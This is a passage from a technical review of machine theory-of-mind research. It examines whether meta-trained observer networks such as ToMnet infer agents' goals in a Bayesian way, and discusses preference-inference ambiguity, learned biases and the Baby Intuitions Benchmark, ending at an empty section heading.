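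*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha et al., 2025) models agents using routines, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing, instead of beliefs and desires. A language model writes short programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, and probabilistic inference weights them by how well they fit. In gridworlds and a household simulator, the method predicted behaviour from few observations better than networks trained to imitate the agents or language models alone. Because "keep your right hand on the wall" is a simple program, the method can represent this habit, which the noisy-rational rule treats as noise. Unlike a planner, however, a routine might not specify what the agent will do when its usual route is blocked.

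Rabinowitz and colleagues had raised the possibility that an observer might learn about other minds from its own, and *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) takes this up. Each agent in the system plans its actions from a goal and a belief, both represented as vectors. It trains a separate network to recover the two vectors from its own past actions, for which the correct vectors are available. Because several goals and beliefs could explain the same actions, the agent also checks whether the recovered vectors would produce those actions again. It then applies the network unchanged to the actions of other agents.

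In simulated combat tasks, agents with this ability had a 54 per cent higher win rate than earlier decentralised systems with the same limited training. Winning is only indirect evidence that they inferred the right goals, since better predictions of any kind could help a team. The method also assumes that other agents act for the same reasons the observer would, so an observer that plans well could misread an agent that plans badly.

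## When meta-trained networks depart from Bayesian inference

The designer of an inverse-planning model writes down its prior, so anyone can check which agents it allows for. A trained network's prior is harder to determine, and the claim that the network performs Bayesian inference can mean two things. The network is trained on a finite set of agents, which the designer usually drew from a wider distribution. It might treat a new agent as one of the training agents or as a new draw from the wider distribution. Either would be Bayesian inference, but the priors differ and the predictions can differ greatly.

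### An example with four agents

Suppose agents choose among four actions (left, right, up and down), and the training population has only four members. Each member has a different favourite action, which it chooses with probability 0.97, and it chooses each of the others with probability 0.01. A new agent goes left three times and up twice.

A memorising predictor assumes that this agent is one of the four. The agent that favours left would make these moves with probability 0.97³ × 0.01², which is 97 times the probability for the agent that favours up, 0.97² × 0.01³. The other two agents are unlikely enough to ignore. The posterior probability of the agent that favours left is therefore 97/98, or about 99 per cent. The predictor gives another move left a probability of 0.96 and another move up only 0.02, because it attributes the two moves up to chance.

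A generalising predictor allows for agents not seen in training. It might start from a uniform Dirichlet prior (α = 1), under which every possible policy is equally likely. The formula for ToMnet's random agents, with four actions instead of five, would then give probabilities of (3 + 1) / (5 + 4) = 0.44 for left and (2 + 1) / (5 + 4) = 0.33 for up.

| Moves seen so far | Memorising predictor: left, up | Generalising predictor: left, up |
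|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 5 left | 0.97, 0.01 | 0.67, 0.11 |
| 3 left, 2 up | 0.96, 0.02 | 0.44, 0.33 |
| 30 left, 20 up | 0.97, 0.01 | 0.57, 0.39 |

(A uniform Dirichlet distribution would hardly ever produce four agents this extreme. The example exaggerates the contrast to make it easy to see.)

More evidence doesn't correct the memorising predictor's errors. If the new agent goes left 60 per cent of the time and up 40 per cent, the predictor soon gives a probability of almost 1 to this being the agent that favours left, and its average loss is then 1.86 per move. Giving all four actions equal probability would produce a loss of only 1.39. The generalising predictor's loss falls towards 0.67, the lowest possible.

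Training nevertheless favours memorising. When the agent that favours left has gone left five times, the expected loss on its next move is 0.17 for the memorising predictor and 0.46 for the generalising one. The log-loss derivation leads to the same conclusion. Genewein and colleagues state that when the training tasks are a finite set, the Bayesian mixture over exactly those tasks is the unique best predictor. So if a network predicts unfamiliar agents the way the generalising predictor does, it has not minimised its training loss. But the training loss depends very little on predictions for records like the new agent's, because only about one in 4,300 five-move records in training would contain three moves left and two up.

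### An experiment with regression tasks

The clearest experiment on which predictor a network learns comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They studied in-context learning, in which a network picks up a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Their tasks were linear regression problems, not agents. Each task was a list *w* of eight numbers that turned an input *x*, also eight numbers, into an output:

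y = w · x + noise

They drew a set of *M* tasks from a Gaussian distribution and trained a transformer on those tasks alone, with fresh inputs and noise each time. The transformer saw up to 16 examples from one task and predicted each output from the examples before it. The tasks correspond to agents, and *M* to the size of the population.

They compared the transformer with two exact Bayesian predictors. The memorising one estimates *w* as a weighted average of the *M* training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

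ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while keeping the estimate from growing too large. It is the Bayesian answer when *w* can be any draw from the Gaussian distribution. If the training tasks are two lines with slopes of 1 and 3, and the examples clearly follow a slope of 2.4, the memorising predictor settles on 3, while ridge regression gives about 2.4.

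When trained on up to about 64 tasks (2⁶), the transformer closely matched the memorising predictor, doing as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved away from the memorising predictor's and towards those of ridge regression. It then did much better on new tasks than a memorising predictor could, but slightly worse than optimal on its training tasks.

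To test whether such a network simply needs more training, Raventós and colleagues kept the tasks the same and increased the number of examples of each. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra training moved the transformer towards memorising, as the derivation predicts. Above the threshold, it moved the transformer closer to ridge regression. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which did not change when they trained it for four times as long.

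Imprecise memorisation of the training tasks does not explain the network's performance either. Raventós and colleagues built a predictor that replaced each training task with a small cloud of similar tasks. They chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better. The threshold also grew only in proportion to the number of dimensions, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with eight dimensions to 2¹⁶ with 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

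### Populations as small as ToMnet's

These thresholds do not apply directly to ToMnet, because they depend on the number of dimensions, the size of the network and the training settings, and nobody can say how many regression tasks correspond to one maze-running agent. But the experiment shows that training on a finite population can lead to either predictor, and a small population with many examples of each member favours memorising.

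ToMnet's neural agents fit that description. Training used only 120 of them, and each appeared about 270,000 times. A memorising observer should do noticeably worse on new agents, but the version with only the character net predicted them almost as well as training agents. This does not rule out memorisation. If new networks of a given type behave almost exactly like old ones, treating a new agent as an old one is a good strategy, and the test can't distinguish the two predictors.

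The random agents raise a similar problem. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared ToMnet with the exact formula only after one and after five observations of the same action. In those cases, a memorising predictor with 1,000 agents would give nearly the same answers as the formula. With α = 3, for example, the formula gives a probability of 0.40 that an agent will go left again after five moves left. I estimate from the sampling error that a set of 1,000 agents would usually come within about 0.02 of that. The comparison is evidence that ToMnet's predictions are Bayesian in one of the two senses, but it doesn't distinguish between them.

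### Generalising first, memorising later

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, followed transformers through training on three kinds of task. One closely resembles predicting the actions of ToMnet's random agents. The network is given a sequence of balls drawn with replacement from an urn and predicts the type of the next one. Each urn, like a random agent, has a fixed set of probabilities, drawn from a uniform Dirichlet distribution as in the four-agent example.

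The networks memorised when trained on few urns, and generalised for as long as Wurgaft and colleagues trained them when there were many. With an intermediate number, they first came close to the generalising predictor and later shifted to the memorising one, so their predictions for new urns improved and then got worse. The same happened with regression and classification. An observer of agents could go through the same stages, so a test at one moment in training might not show whether it would later shift to memorising.

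Two theoretical papers derive similar behaviour from simplified models. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), the tasks are documents generated from a mixture of topics. If there are enough topics, a general solution emerges first and a specialised one later replaces it. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

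Researchers disagree about whether a network trained on a large enough population would generalise for ever. Raventós and colleagues' results suggest that it would, but Wurgaft and colleagues say they have refuted this. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformer kept moving closer to both predictors but approached the memorising one faster. They expect it to memorise eventually, though perhaps only after very long training. This is an extrapolation from experiments with far fewer tasks than the 16,384 at which Raventós and colleagues' larger transformer changed direction.

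Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for both outcomes. They trained small transformers on a set of Markov chains, sequences in which each state depends only on the one before, much as an agent's next move might depend on its last. They identified two thresholds:

- Below the lower threshold, the network memorises without ever reaching the best generalising solution. Different circuits inside the network develop at different speeds, and the memorising one wins the race.
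- Between the thresholds, the network generalises and then memorises. The time it spends generalising grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the upper threshold, so halving that distance makes the period four times as long.
- Above the upper threshold, the network seems unable to store and retrieve the individual chains reliably. Gibson and colleagues therefore expect it to go on generalising indefinitely.

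### Two defences of the Bayesian view

People who regard meta-trained networks as Bayesian can reply that the derivation always assumed realisability and convergence. On this view, a network that generalises has too little capacity or training, and its departure from the optimum is an ordinary approximation error.

The evidence on capacity partly supports this. Wurgaft and colleagues' networks memorised more when they had wider layers, and Raventós and colleagues' smaller transformer needed more tasks to start generalising when they made it wider or deeper, though widening their larger transformer made no difference. Appeals to training time are weaker, because answering every failure to memorise with "train it for longer" makes the claim untestable. A researcher could avoid this by using Gibson and colleagues' thresholds to estimate from shorter runs when a network should start memorising,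 and then checking whether it does.

Even so, limited capacity doesn't explain why a network that can't memorise ends up so close to the correct generalising predictor. It could have ended up with any number of poor approximations, such as the blurred one that Raventós and colleagues ruled out. Wurgaft and colleagues offer an explanation, which is that networks have a bias towards simple solutions. They treat training itself as Bayesian inference, with the two predictors as the hypotheses. The log-odds of memorising over generalising are

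η = c × N^(1−a) × ΔL(M) − ln 2 × (K_mem(M)^b − K_gen^b)

Here *N* is the amount of training and *M* the number of tasks. ΔL is how much memorising reduces the loss on the training tasks. K_mem and K_gen measure the complexity of the two predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing each predictor's code and data. They fit *a*, *b* and *c* to the networks' behaviour. The network's prediction is an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds. With η = 2, for example, the memorising predictor has a weight of 0.88.

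The formula accounts for the main findings. A memorising predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the population. Its advantage in loss over a generalising predictor also shrinks, because a larger set of tasks more closely resembles the distribution that produced it. A larger population therefore favours generalising, while longer training favours memorising because it gives more weight to the loss.

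On this view the generalising network is Bayesian after all, given a prior that favours simple predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues write that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. Those assumptions can be checked, because the formula makes predictions that could fail. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers to some combinations of population size and training time and predicted the networks' outputs for others. In the urn experiments, the predicted and actual outputs had an average rank correlation of 0.97. The formula also correctly predicted that the time before a network starts to memorise grows faster than the number of tasks.

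The theory doesn't fit all the results. In three of the classification experiments, the measure of complexity failed to predict that networks would memorise small sets, and Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising program by five to improve the fit. With a constant learning rate, the networks also didn't reach full memorisation, which the theory doesn't predict. Lowering the rate during training helped, but in one regression experiment it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000.

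I think the defence makes a good case that training weighs accuracy against simplicity in a roughly Bayesian way. But the original claim was that the finished network uses the training population as its prior. The defence doesn't show this, and for a large population it implies the opposite. That is good for an observer of agents, which is usually meant to predict agents that were not in the training set.

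### Testing for any prior at all

Someone could retreat further and say only that the network behaves as if it had some prior or other. This is still testable. If an agent's policy stays fixed and its moves are independent of one another, their order carries no information. A Bayesian observer's predictions must then have what statisticians call the martingale property:

P(move n + 1 is a | first n moves) = P(move n + k is a | first n moves)

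In other words, an observer that imagines the agent's next few moves, using its own predictions, must not change its mind on average, because it has learned nothing new. The generalising predictor from the four-agent example passes. After three moves left and two up, it gives left a probability of 4/9. If it imagines another move left, the probability rises to 5/10, and if it imagines any other move, it falls to 4/10. The average is

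4/9 × 5/10 + 5/9 × 4/10 = 4/9

The memorising predictor also passes, so the test can't identify which prior a network has. But failing it rules out every prior over fixed policies of this kind.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the test to Llama 2, Mistral and several versions of GPT, up to GPT-4. In one experiment, they showed the models 50 simulated coin tosses and had them generate more. Most models satisfied the martingale property over the next 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more frequent over 100. With numbers from a Gaussian distribution, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated on invented patient records written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

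Small errors could explain some of the failures over long sequences. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of making an error at each step, it will make at least one in 22 per cent of sequences of 25 steps and 63 per cent of sequences of 100. Falck and colleagues recognised this and mostly used short sequences, where the Gaussian results are still evidence against Bayesian inference. A more serious problem is that the test assumes a fixed source. A Bayesian observer that expects customers' tastes to change should be less sure about a visit next month than about one tomorrow, so it would also fail the test. Ordinary text often changes subject, and a language model may have learned to expect this.

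These were also general language models that had not been trained on coins with known biases, so we can't infer from the results how a network like ToMnet would perform. In most experiments, the order of past episodes doesn't affect ToMnet's predictions, but that alone doesn't guarantee the martingale property, because the predictions could still drift as imagined episodes accumulate.

### An experiment on agents that would decide

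Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, infer a network's prior from sequences it generates. A trained transformer generates a long sequence with no starting observations, and the frequencies of the outcomes give one draw from its implicit prior. If the transformer starts from real observations instead, the frequencies give a draw from its posterior. In the four-agent example, both predictors give every first move a probability of 0.25, but the memorising predictor would generate only sequences in which one action makes up about 97 per cent of the moves, while the generalising predictor would generate every kind of mixture.

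Aswadi and colleagues tried the method on urns, regression and Markov chains. With eight training tasks (four for the Markov chains), the recovered prior matched the training set. As the number of tasks grew, the recovered posterior moved towards the generalising one, so the change that Raventós and colleagues saw in predictions also appears in the network's implicit beliefs. On one regression problem unlike those in training, the recovered posterior matched neither predictor. Aswadi and colleagues can't tell whether the network departed from both or the method failed, because the method relies on conditions much like the martingale property that are hard to verify for a trained network.

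Researchers could test these ideas on ToMnet's random agents, because both exact predictions are easy to compute. They could train observers on 4, 64, 1,000 and 16,000 agents from the same Dirichlet distribution, then test them on new agents whose records make the two predictors disagree, such as three moves left and two up. They would need to write down the expected result of longer training beforehand, and test each observer at several points in training and at several network sizes. If longer training moved even the observers trained on the largest populations towards the memorising predictor, the original claim would hold, and their generalising would have been temporary. If it moved them towards the Dirichlet formula, they would be Bayesian only with respect to the wider distribution. Predictions that matched neither, or that failed the martingale test, would count against both versions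 of the claim.

Experiments should vary the number of agents separately from their diversity. An observer might learn less from sixteen thousand agents that all favour left than from a hundred varied ones. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks occupy, and shows that such diversity can let a network generalise to tasks that had zero probability in training.

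The neural agents have no formula for the wider distribution, but a researcher with the original files could still compute the memorising prediction by running the 120 training agents again. For each test agent, the researcher would calculate how probable its past moves were under each training agent, weight the training agents accordingly, and average their next-action probabilities. A fair comparison would include a blurred version, as in the regression experiment, because an exact one would soon put nearly all its weight on a single wrong agent. If the calculation gave predictions similar to ToMnet's and a loss close to its 0.73, ToMnet would probably be treating new agents as combinations of old ones. If ToMnet's loss were clearly lower, it would have learned something about the process that produces such agents.

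## Which distinctions between agents a training population teaches

The loss rewards accurate predictions, so it rewards an observer for distinguishing two agents only if they act differently in the situations it trains on. The observer can therefore fail to learn some differences between agents even when the training population contains thousands of varied ones.

### How much a distinction is worth

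Suppose agents A and B are equally common and, in some situation, choose their next action with probabilities p_A and p_B. An observer that recognises each agent can predict its policy exactly. One that can't tell them apart does best by predicting the average, m = (p_A + p_B) / 2. By the log-loss derivation, its extra loss is the divergence between the agent's policy and m. The most an observer can gain by separating the two agents is therefore

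gain = average over training situations of [½ × D_KL(p_A ‖ m) + ½ × D_KL(p_B ‖ m)]

The expression in brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Rabinowitz and colleagues used to measure the effect of swaps. It is zero in any situation where the two agents have the same policy. The average weights each situation by how often it comes up in training, so a difference that appears only in rare situations adds little to it.

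For example, suppose that at a certain kind of fork A goes left with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and they behave identically everywhere else. The divergence at the fork is 0.37. Separating the agents reduces the average loss by 0.037 if one training situation in ten is such a fork, and by 0.0037 if one in a hundred is. An observer with an information bottleneck is also penalized for the information it stores. In the earlier example, the penalty for keeping two groups apart was 0.023, so with that encoding the distinction is worth storing in the first population but not in the second.

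Two results from ToMnet fit this account. With a bottleneck, its embeddings clearly separated blind agents and agents with 3 by 3 windows, but hardly separated agents with 7 by 7 windows from those with 9 by 9. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that past behaviour contains little evidence of this difference, or that distinguishing the two has little benefit. The maze's geometry supports this. From the middle of an 11 by 11 maze, an agent sees 49 squares with the smaller window and 81 with the larger, and it can remember earlier views. The two kinds of agent should act differently mainly when something important is just beyond the smaller window, and even then a single step may bring it into view.

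Agents with 3 by 3 windows were easier to recognise, and they reacted more strongly than the others when a swap changed the square next to them. Rabinowitz and colleagues speculate that these agents learned to respond at once because their next step could take the object out of sight, while agents with larger windows could wait.

The preferences of blind agents do not affect how they move, so encoding those preferences would not improve ToMnet's predictions at all, and its embedding correctly omits them.

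Two agents can also behave alike throughout training and differently elsewhere. Suppose one customer always buys noodles and another always goes to the stall with the red awning. In every square in the training set, the noodle stall has the red awning, so the two customers always take the same steps. If the stallholders then swap awnings, the customers go to different stalls. The training set contains no such case, so the observer's prediction depends on its other inductive biases, and two observers that fit the training data equally well could disagree. Adding more customers in the same squares wouldn't help, but adding squares with the awnings swapped would.

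### One behaviour, many possible goals

More varied squares would separate those two customers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that would remain even if an observer had seen what an agent does in every possible situation. They split an agent into a reward function *R*, which represents what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, habits and biases. A pair fits the agent's policy π if

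p(R) = π

Any reward function can satisfy this, because the planner could ignore the reward and always return π. Here are five pairs that fit a customer who crosses the square for noodles.

| What the customer wants | How the customer plans |
|---|---|
| Noodles | Fairly sensibly |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |
| To take each of these steps for its own sake | Takes whichever step is most rewarding now |
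| To avoid taking each of these steps | Takes whichever step is least rewarding now |
| To avoid noodles | Exactly as the sensible planner would if the reward were reversed |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't justify choosing the first description, although most people would choose it because it seems simpler and more natural. They measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that produces any fitting pair needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into the second, third or fourth pair in the table. These three pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The last pair differs from the first by two minus signs, so it is about as simple.

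This remains true even if wanting noodles is the most compact explanation of the customer's route, because the "fixed habit" can include the entire calculation of how to reach the noodles. That calculation is then part of the planner, and the reward is left empty.

The proof applies to programming languages in which these conversions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the intended pair is more complex than the odd pairs. The intended pair would have to specify the strength of every human bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this argument, because even equal complexity would give an observer no reason to prefer the intended pair.

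Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't learn these from behaviour alone. The noisy-rational rule is one such assumption. People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions.

The ambiguity doesn't matter for an observer that only predicts, because all five pairs produce the same walk and therefore the same loss. It matters when someone reads the observer's embedding as a goal. Rabinowitz and colleagues could safely colour their planners by preferred object because they had written the reward functions and knew that the planners maximised them. Someone who trained an embedding on people would not have that knowledge. A dimension that separated far-stall customers from near-stall ones might reflect taste, habit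 or a mistaken belief about prices, and anyone using it to order a customer's lunch would need to know which.

Irrational behaviour can sometimes make a goal easier to infer, provided the observer knows what kind of irrationality to expect. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so its move does not reveal what it wants. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so its move does reveal its goal.

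### Learning people's biases instead of assuming them

If no fixed rule describes how people plan, one option is to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In their example, a student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early, and misses the deadline. A noisy-rational model can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

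Shah and colleagues simulated agents in 14 by 14 gridworlds with seven rewarding or punishing squares. One agent was optimal, and five had systematic biases. For example, the myopic agent looked only a few steps ahead, and the overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping into a dangerous square. Each of the six also had a noisy version. A neural network took a maze and a reward function as input and learned to output the agent's policy. Once the network had learned to imitate how the agent planned, the researchers inferred the reward by adjusting it until the network's output matched the agent's behaviour.

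They assumed throughout that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, some rewards were known, so the network learned the planner from 7,000 policies with known rewards and then inferred the rewards for another 1,000. In the other, no rewards were known, but they assumed that the agent was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

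They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the agent's actions after the walls had moved. The figures below are percentages.

| Method | Reward earned, average over 12 agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Actions predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal agent | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
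| Network that assumes a noisy-rational agent | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Exact planning algorithm instead of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 25.7 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from replacing an exact planning algorithm with a network is much larger than this benefit. Their figures support this for agents without noise, because the exact algorithm recovered those agents' rewards well even when the agents were biased. It did very badly on some noisy agents, scoring below 9 per cent on two, which pulled its average below those of both successful learning methods. The better approach therefore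 depends on how noisy people are.

The last two rows are directly relevant to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The network that learned everything from scratch predicted the optimal agent's actions best but learned almost nothing about its goals, while the exact algorithm recovered those goals best and predicted the actions worst. Accuracy is an imperfect measure here because several actions are often equally good, but the result shows that predicting an agent's actions well does not guarantee that a network has recovered what the agent wants.

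The experiments used simulated agents, and real people may plan differently in different tasks. Shah and colleagues suggest using meta-learning to learn a prior over planners, and networks such as ToMnet to infer beliefs. Such a prior would reduce the need to choose a bias in advance, but researchers would still need some assumption that links behaviour to goals.

### When training misses a useful distinction

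A distinction can be valuable but hard to learn. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob either passes or guesses the number, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong. He then learns the answer. Different Alices use different codes, so Bob has to work out each new partner's code as he plays.

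Bob can score much higher in this game by adapting to his partner. Suppose all 24 one-to-one codes are equally common. If Bob passes whenever a signal is new and guesses correctly whenever he has seen it before, he scores about 12 points out of 16. If he ignores what he has learned about his partner, his best strategy is to pass every time, which scores 0. A single network trained with a small pool of Alices did about as well as Ni and colleagues' method of choosing among specialists. With larger pools, the single network settled on one general strategy and did worse than their method. Ni and colleagues think training gets stuck on a general strategy because it is easier to learn than an adaptive one, which requires memory and several different responses.

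The regression transformers of Raventós and colleagues benefited from a larger set of tasks, so diversity alone doesn't determine the outcome. The contrast may be due to training, since an observer like ToMnet learns from the correct answer to every prediction, while a player has to discover a good strategy from its rewards. The results from Ni and colleagues' game are therefore stronger evidence of a problem for agents that must act on what they infer than for observers that only predict. Because the comparison is between scores, it also doesn't show which partners the network represented as different.

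A network can also learn a statistical pattern that accompanies a distinction without learning the distinction itself. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, using grid puzzles rather than predictions about agents. A player uncovers tiles on a 7 by 7 grid, trying to find all the red ones while revealing as few blue ones as possible. In each set of puzzles, the red tiles follow one of eight rules, such as forming a rectangle or a symmetrical pattern.

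For each rule, the researchers made a matching set of "metamers", named after colours that look identical but are different mixtures of light. They trained a network to guess a hidden tile from the others, then had it redraw each tile of a random grid in turn, for 20 rounds. The resulting grids had similar numbers of red tiles and similar local patterns to the grids generated from the rule, with a few exceptions for pyramids and symmetry, but were not generated from the rule themselves.

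Kumar and colleagues trained separate networks on each set and recruited 800 people who played without any training. People did better on grids made from rules than on metamers (t = 13.8, where t measures a difference relative to random variation). The networks did better on metamers (t = 4.9), as did three other architectures, including a transformer. People beat the main network on seven of the eight sets of rule-based grids. The network beat people on seven of the eight sets of metamers, but its overall advantage on metamers was not statistically significant (p = 0.34).

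The exceptions were that the main network did better on rule-based rectangles and crosses than on their metamers, and that people did no better on symmetrical grids than on the matched ones. A neural network also produced the metamers, so other networks may find its patterns easier. The results are good evidence that people and networks find different patterns easy to learn, but weaker evidence that the networks had learned no rules. Stronger evidence of that comes from one partly uncovered symmetrical grid, where the network chose a tile that symmetry guaranteed to be blue, though the researchers picked such examples from rules on which the network did especially badly.

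Kumar and colleagues count ToMnet among the systems whose success on held-out tasks leaves this question open. Researchers could make metamers of a population of planning agents by training a network to copy the planners' local habits of movement without planning a route. They could then train one observer on the planners and another on the copies. If the second observer predicted the copies as well as the first predicted the planners, accurate prediction would be poor evidence that either had learned about goals.

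### Adding descriptions and programs to training

Changing what a network has to predict can change the abstractions it learns, even if the tasks stay the same. *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) showed this with smaller grid puzzles of the same kind. The researchers first collected patterns that people find natural. Each participant saw a 4 by 4 grid with one hidden tile and guessed its colour, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the grid. The next participant received the updated grid with another tile hidden. The researchers kept the 500 most probable grids and used a neural network to make control grids with similar statistics.

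They trained a network to play on the human grids only. It still did better on the control grids, which it had never trained on, than on new human grids (p < 0.0001). People showed the opposite pattern. The researchers then gave the network a second task during training, which was to predict a vector that represented the whole hidden grid:

loss = L_play + c × L_description

The first term trains the network to play well, the second penalises errors in the predicted vector, and *c* sets how much those errors count. The vector came from one of five sources. Fifteen networks were trained with each source, and their performance was compared on new human grids and control grids.

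| Source of the vector | Where the network did better |
|---|---|
| People's descriptions, such as "U shape" | Human grids (p < 0.0001) |
| Automatic lists of the red tiles' rows and columns | Control grids (p = 0.0016) |
| Programs that could reuse learned subroutines | Human grids (p < 0.0001) |
| Programs built only from basic drawing commands | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |
| The grid itself | No significant difference (p = 0.25) |

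Training on people's descriptions also made the network worse at the control grids than it was without a second task (p = 0.021). The descriptions shifted its inductive bias towards the patterns that people expect. The worse performance on the control grids makes it unlikely that they simply provided more information or made the network better at everything.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the shift to abstraction. People's descriptions were on average shorter than the automatic lists, and learned subroutines also shortened the programs. Grids with shorter human descriptions tended to have shorter programs, but only when the programs could use the subroutines. Comparing programs with and without subroutines is especially useful because neither kind contained human language.

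The second task makes some distinctions more useful for prediction. Two grids that call for the same next move may have different descriptions, so the network now predicts better if it distinguishes them. Rabinowitz and colleagues did something similar with agents when they trained ToMnet to predict belief reports, which rewarded it for tracking false beliefs that might never affect an action.

Nobody in these experiments trained an observer on people's descriptions of other agents, but doing so is a plausible response to Armstrong and Mindermann. Someone who explains that a customer "wanted noodles but thought the stall was shut" is using shared assumptions about goals and mistakes that can't be seen in the customer's movements alone. An observer trained on many such explanations could learn those assumptions. It would then describe agents much as people do, and would probably repeat people's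 misjudgements. The cost of collecting descriptions would be another obstacle, since Kumar and colleagues needed 9 to 12 for each 16-tile grid and expect the expense to grow quickly in richer environments.

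## Whether learned expectations carry over to new situations

An observer that learns only the distinctions useful in training should make mistakes in situations that training didn't cover. Researchers can check this with an out-of-distribution test, which uses agents or situations that differ systematically from those in training. Rabinowitz and colleagues ran a few such tests, including the one with swaps, which ToMnet had not seen before. But in most of their experiments, the same procedure generated the training and test mazes, so a network could do well with rules that hold only in mazes like those.

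### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, based a harder test on developmental psychologists' findings about infants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed their hierarchical Bayesian model for this benchmark. Each episode has nine short videos of simple shapes moving around a 10 by 10 grid, seen from above. The first eight are familiarisation trials, which usually show one agent behaving consistently. The ninth has an expected version, in which the agent's behaviour fits what it did earlier, and an unexpected version, in which it doesn't.

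Psychologists use the same design with infants, who tend to look longer at events that surprise them. Gandhi and colleagues measure a network's surprise as its largest prediction error at any step. The network passes a pair if this error is higher for the unexpected ending, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Each of the five tasks has 1,000 pairs.

The unexpected ending usually looks more like the familiarisation trials than the expected ending does. In the preference task, an agent walks to the same one of two objects eight times, and that object stays in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. In the expected ending, the agent takes a new path to the object it chose before, while in the unexpected ending it takes the old path and reaches the other object. An observer that has only memorised the route will therefore find the expected ending more surprising.

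Gandhi and colleagues provide 28,000 training episodes, all with expected endings. The episodes come from four tasks, and each test changes or combines those tasks.

| Training task | Episodes | What the tests change |
|---|---|---|
| An agent walks to a single object | 10,000 | There are two objects, or the walls move |
| An agent chooses between two objects right beside it | 10,000 | The objects are further away |
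| A new agent replaces the first, with one object nearby | 4,000 | There are two objects, and the new agent appears only in the ninth video |
| A barrier shuts the agent in, and it uses a key to get out | 4,000 | The barrier is around the object or out of the way |

To pass the preference task, a network must combine what it learned about walking from the first training task with what it learned about preferences from the second.

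#### The networks

Gandhi and colleagues tested three main networks, all inspired by ToMnet. One predicts the next frame of the video. The other two use behaviour cloning, meaning they learn to reproduce the agent's next move. One of these reads the familiarisation trials as sequences, and the other reads a random sample of individual moves without their order.

Each network averages its past observations into a character embedding, much as ToMnet sums over past episodes, and then predicts from that embedding and the current frame. These networks have no counterpart to ToMnet's mental state net, which processes the earlier steps of the current episode. Their failures are therefore good evidence about the general approach but only indirect evidence about ToMnet.

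They also minimise squared error instead of log loss, which affects what the scores mean. Suppose one object is to the right (+1) and the other to the left (−1), and a network's evidence gives a move to the right a probability of *p*. The single number with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 2p − 1. The error is then

4(1 − p)² if the agent goes right, and 4p² if it goes left

so a move to the right is less surprising whenever *p* is above one half. In this simple case a network that is 51 per cent sure passes as easily as one that is 99 per cent sure. The scores show which way a network leans, but not whether its confidence is what Bayes' rule would give.

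### The scores and the shortcuts

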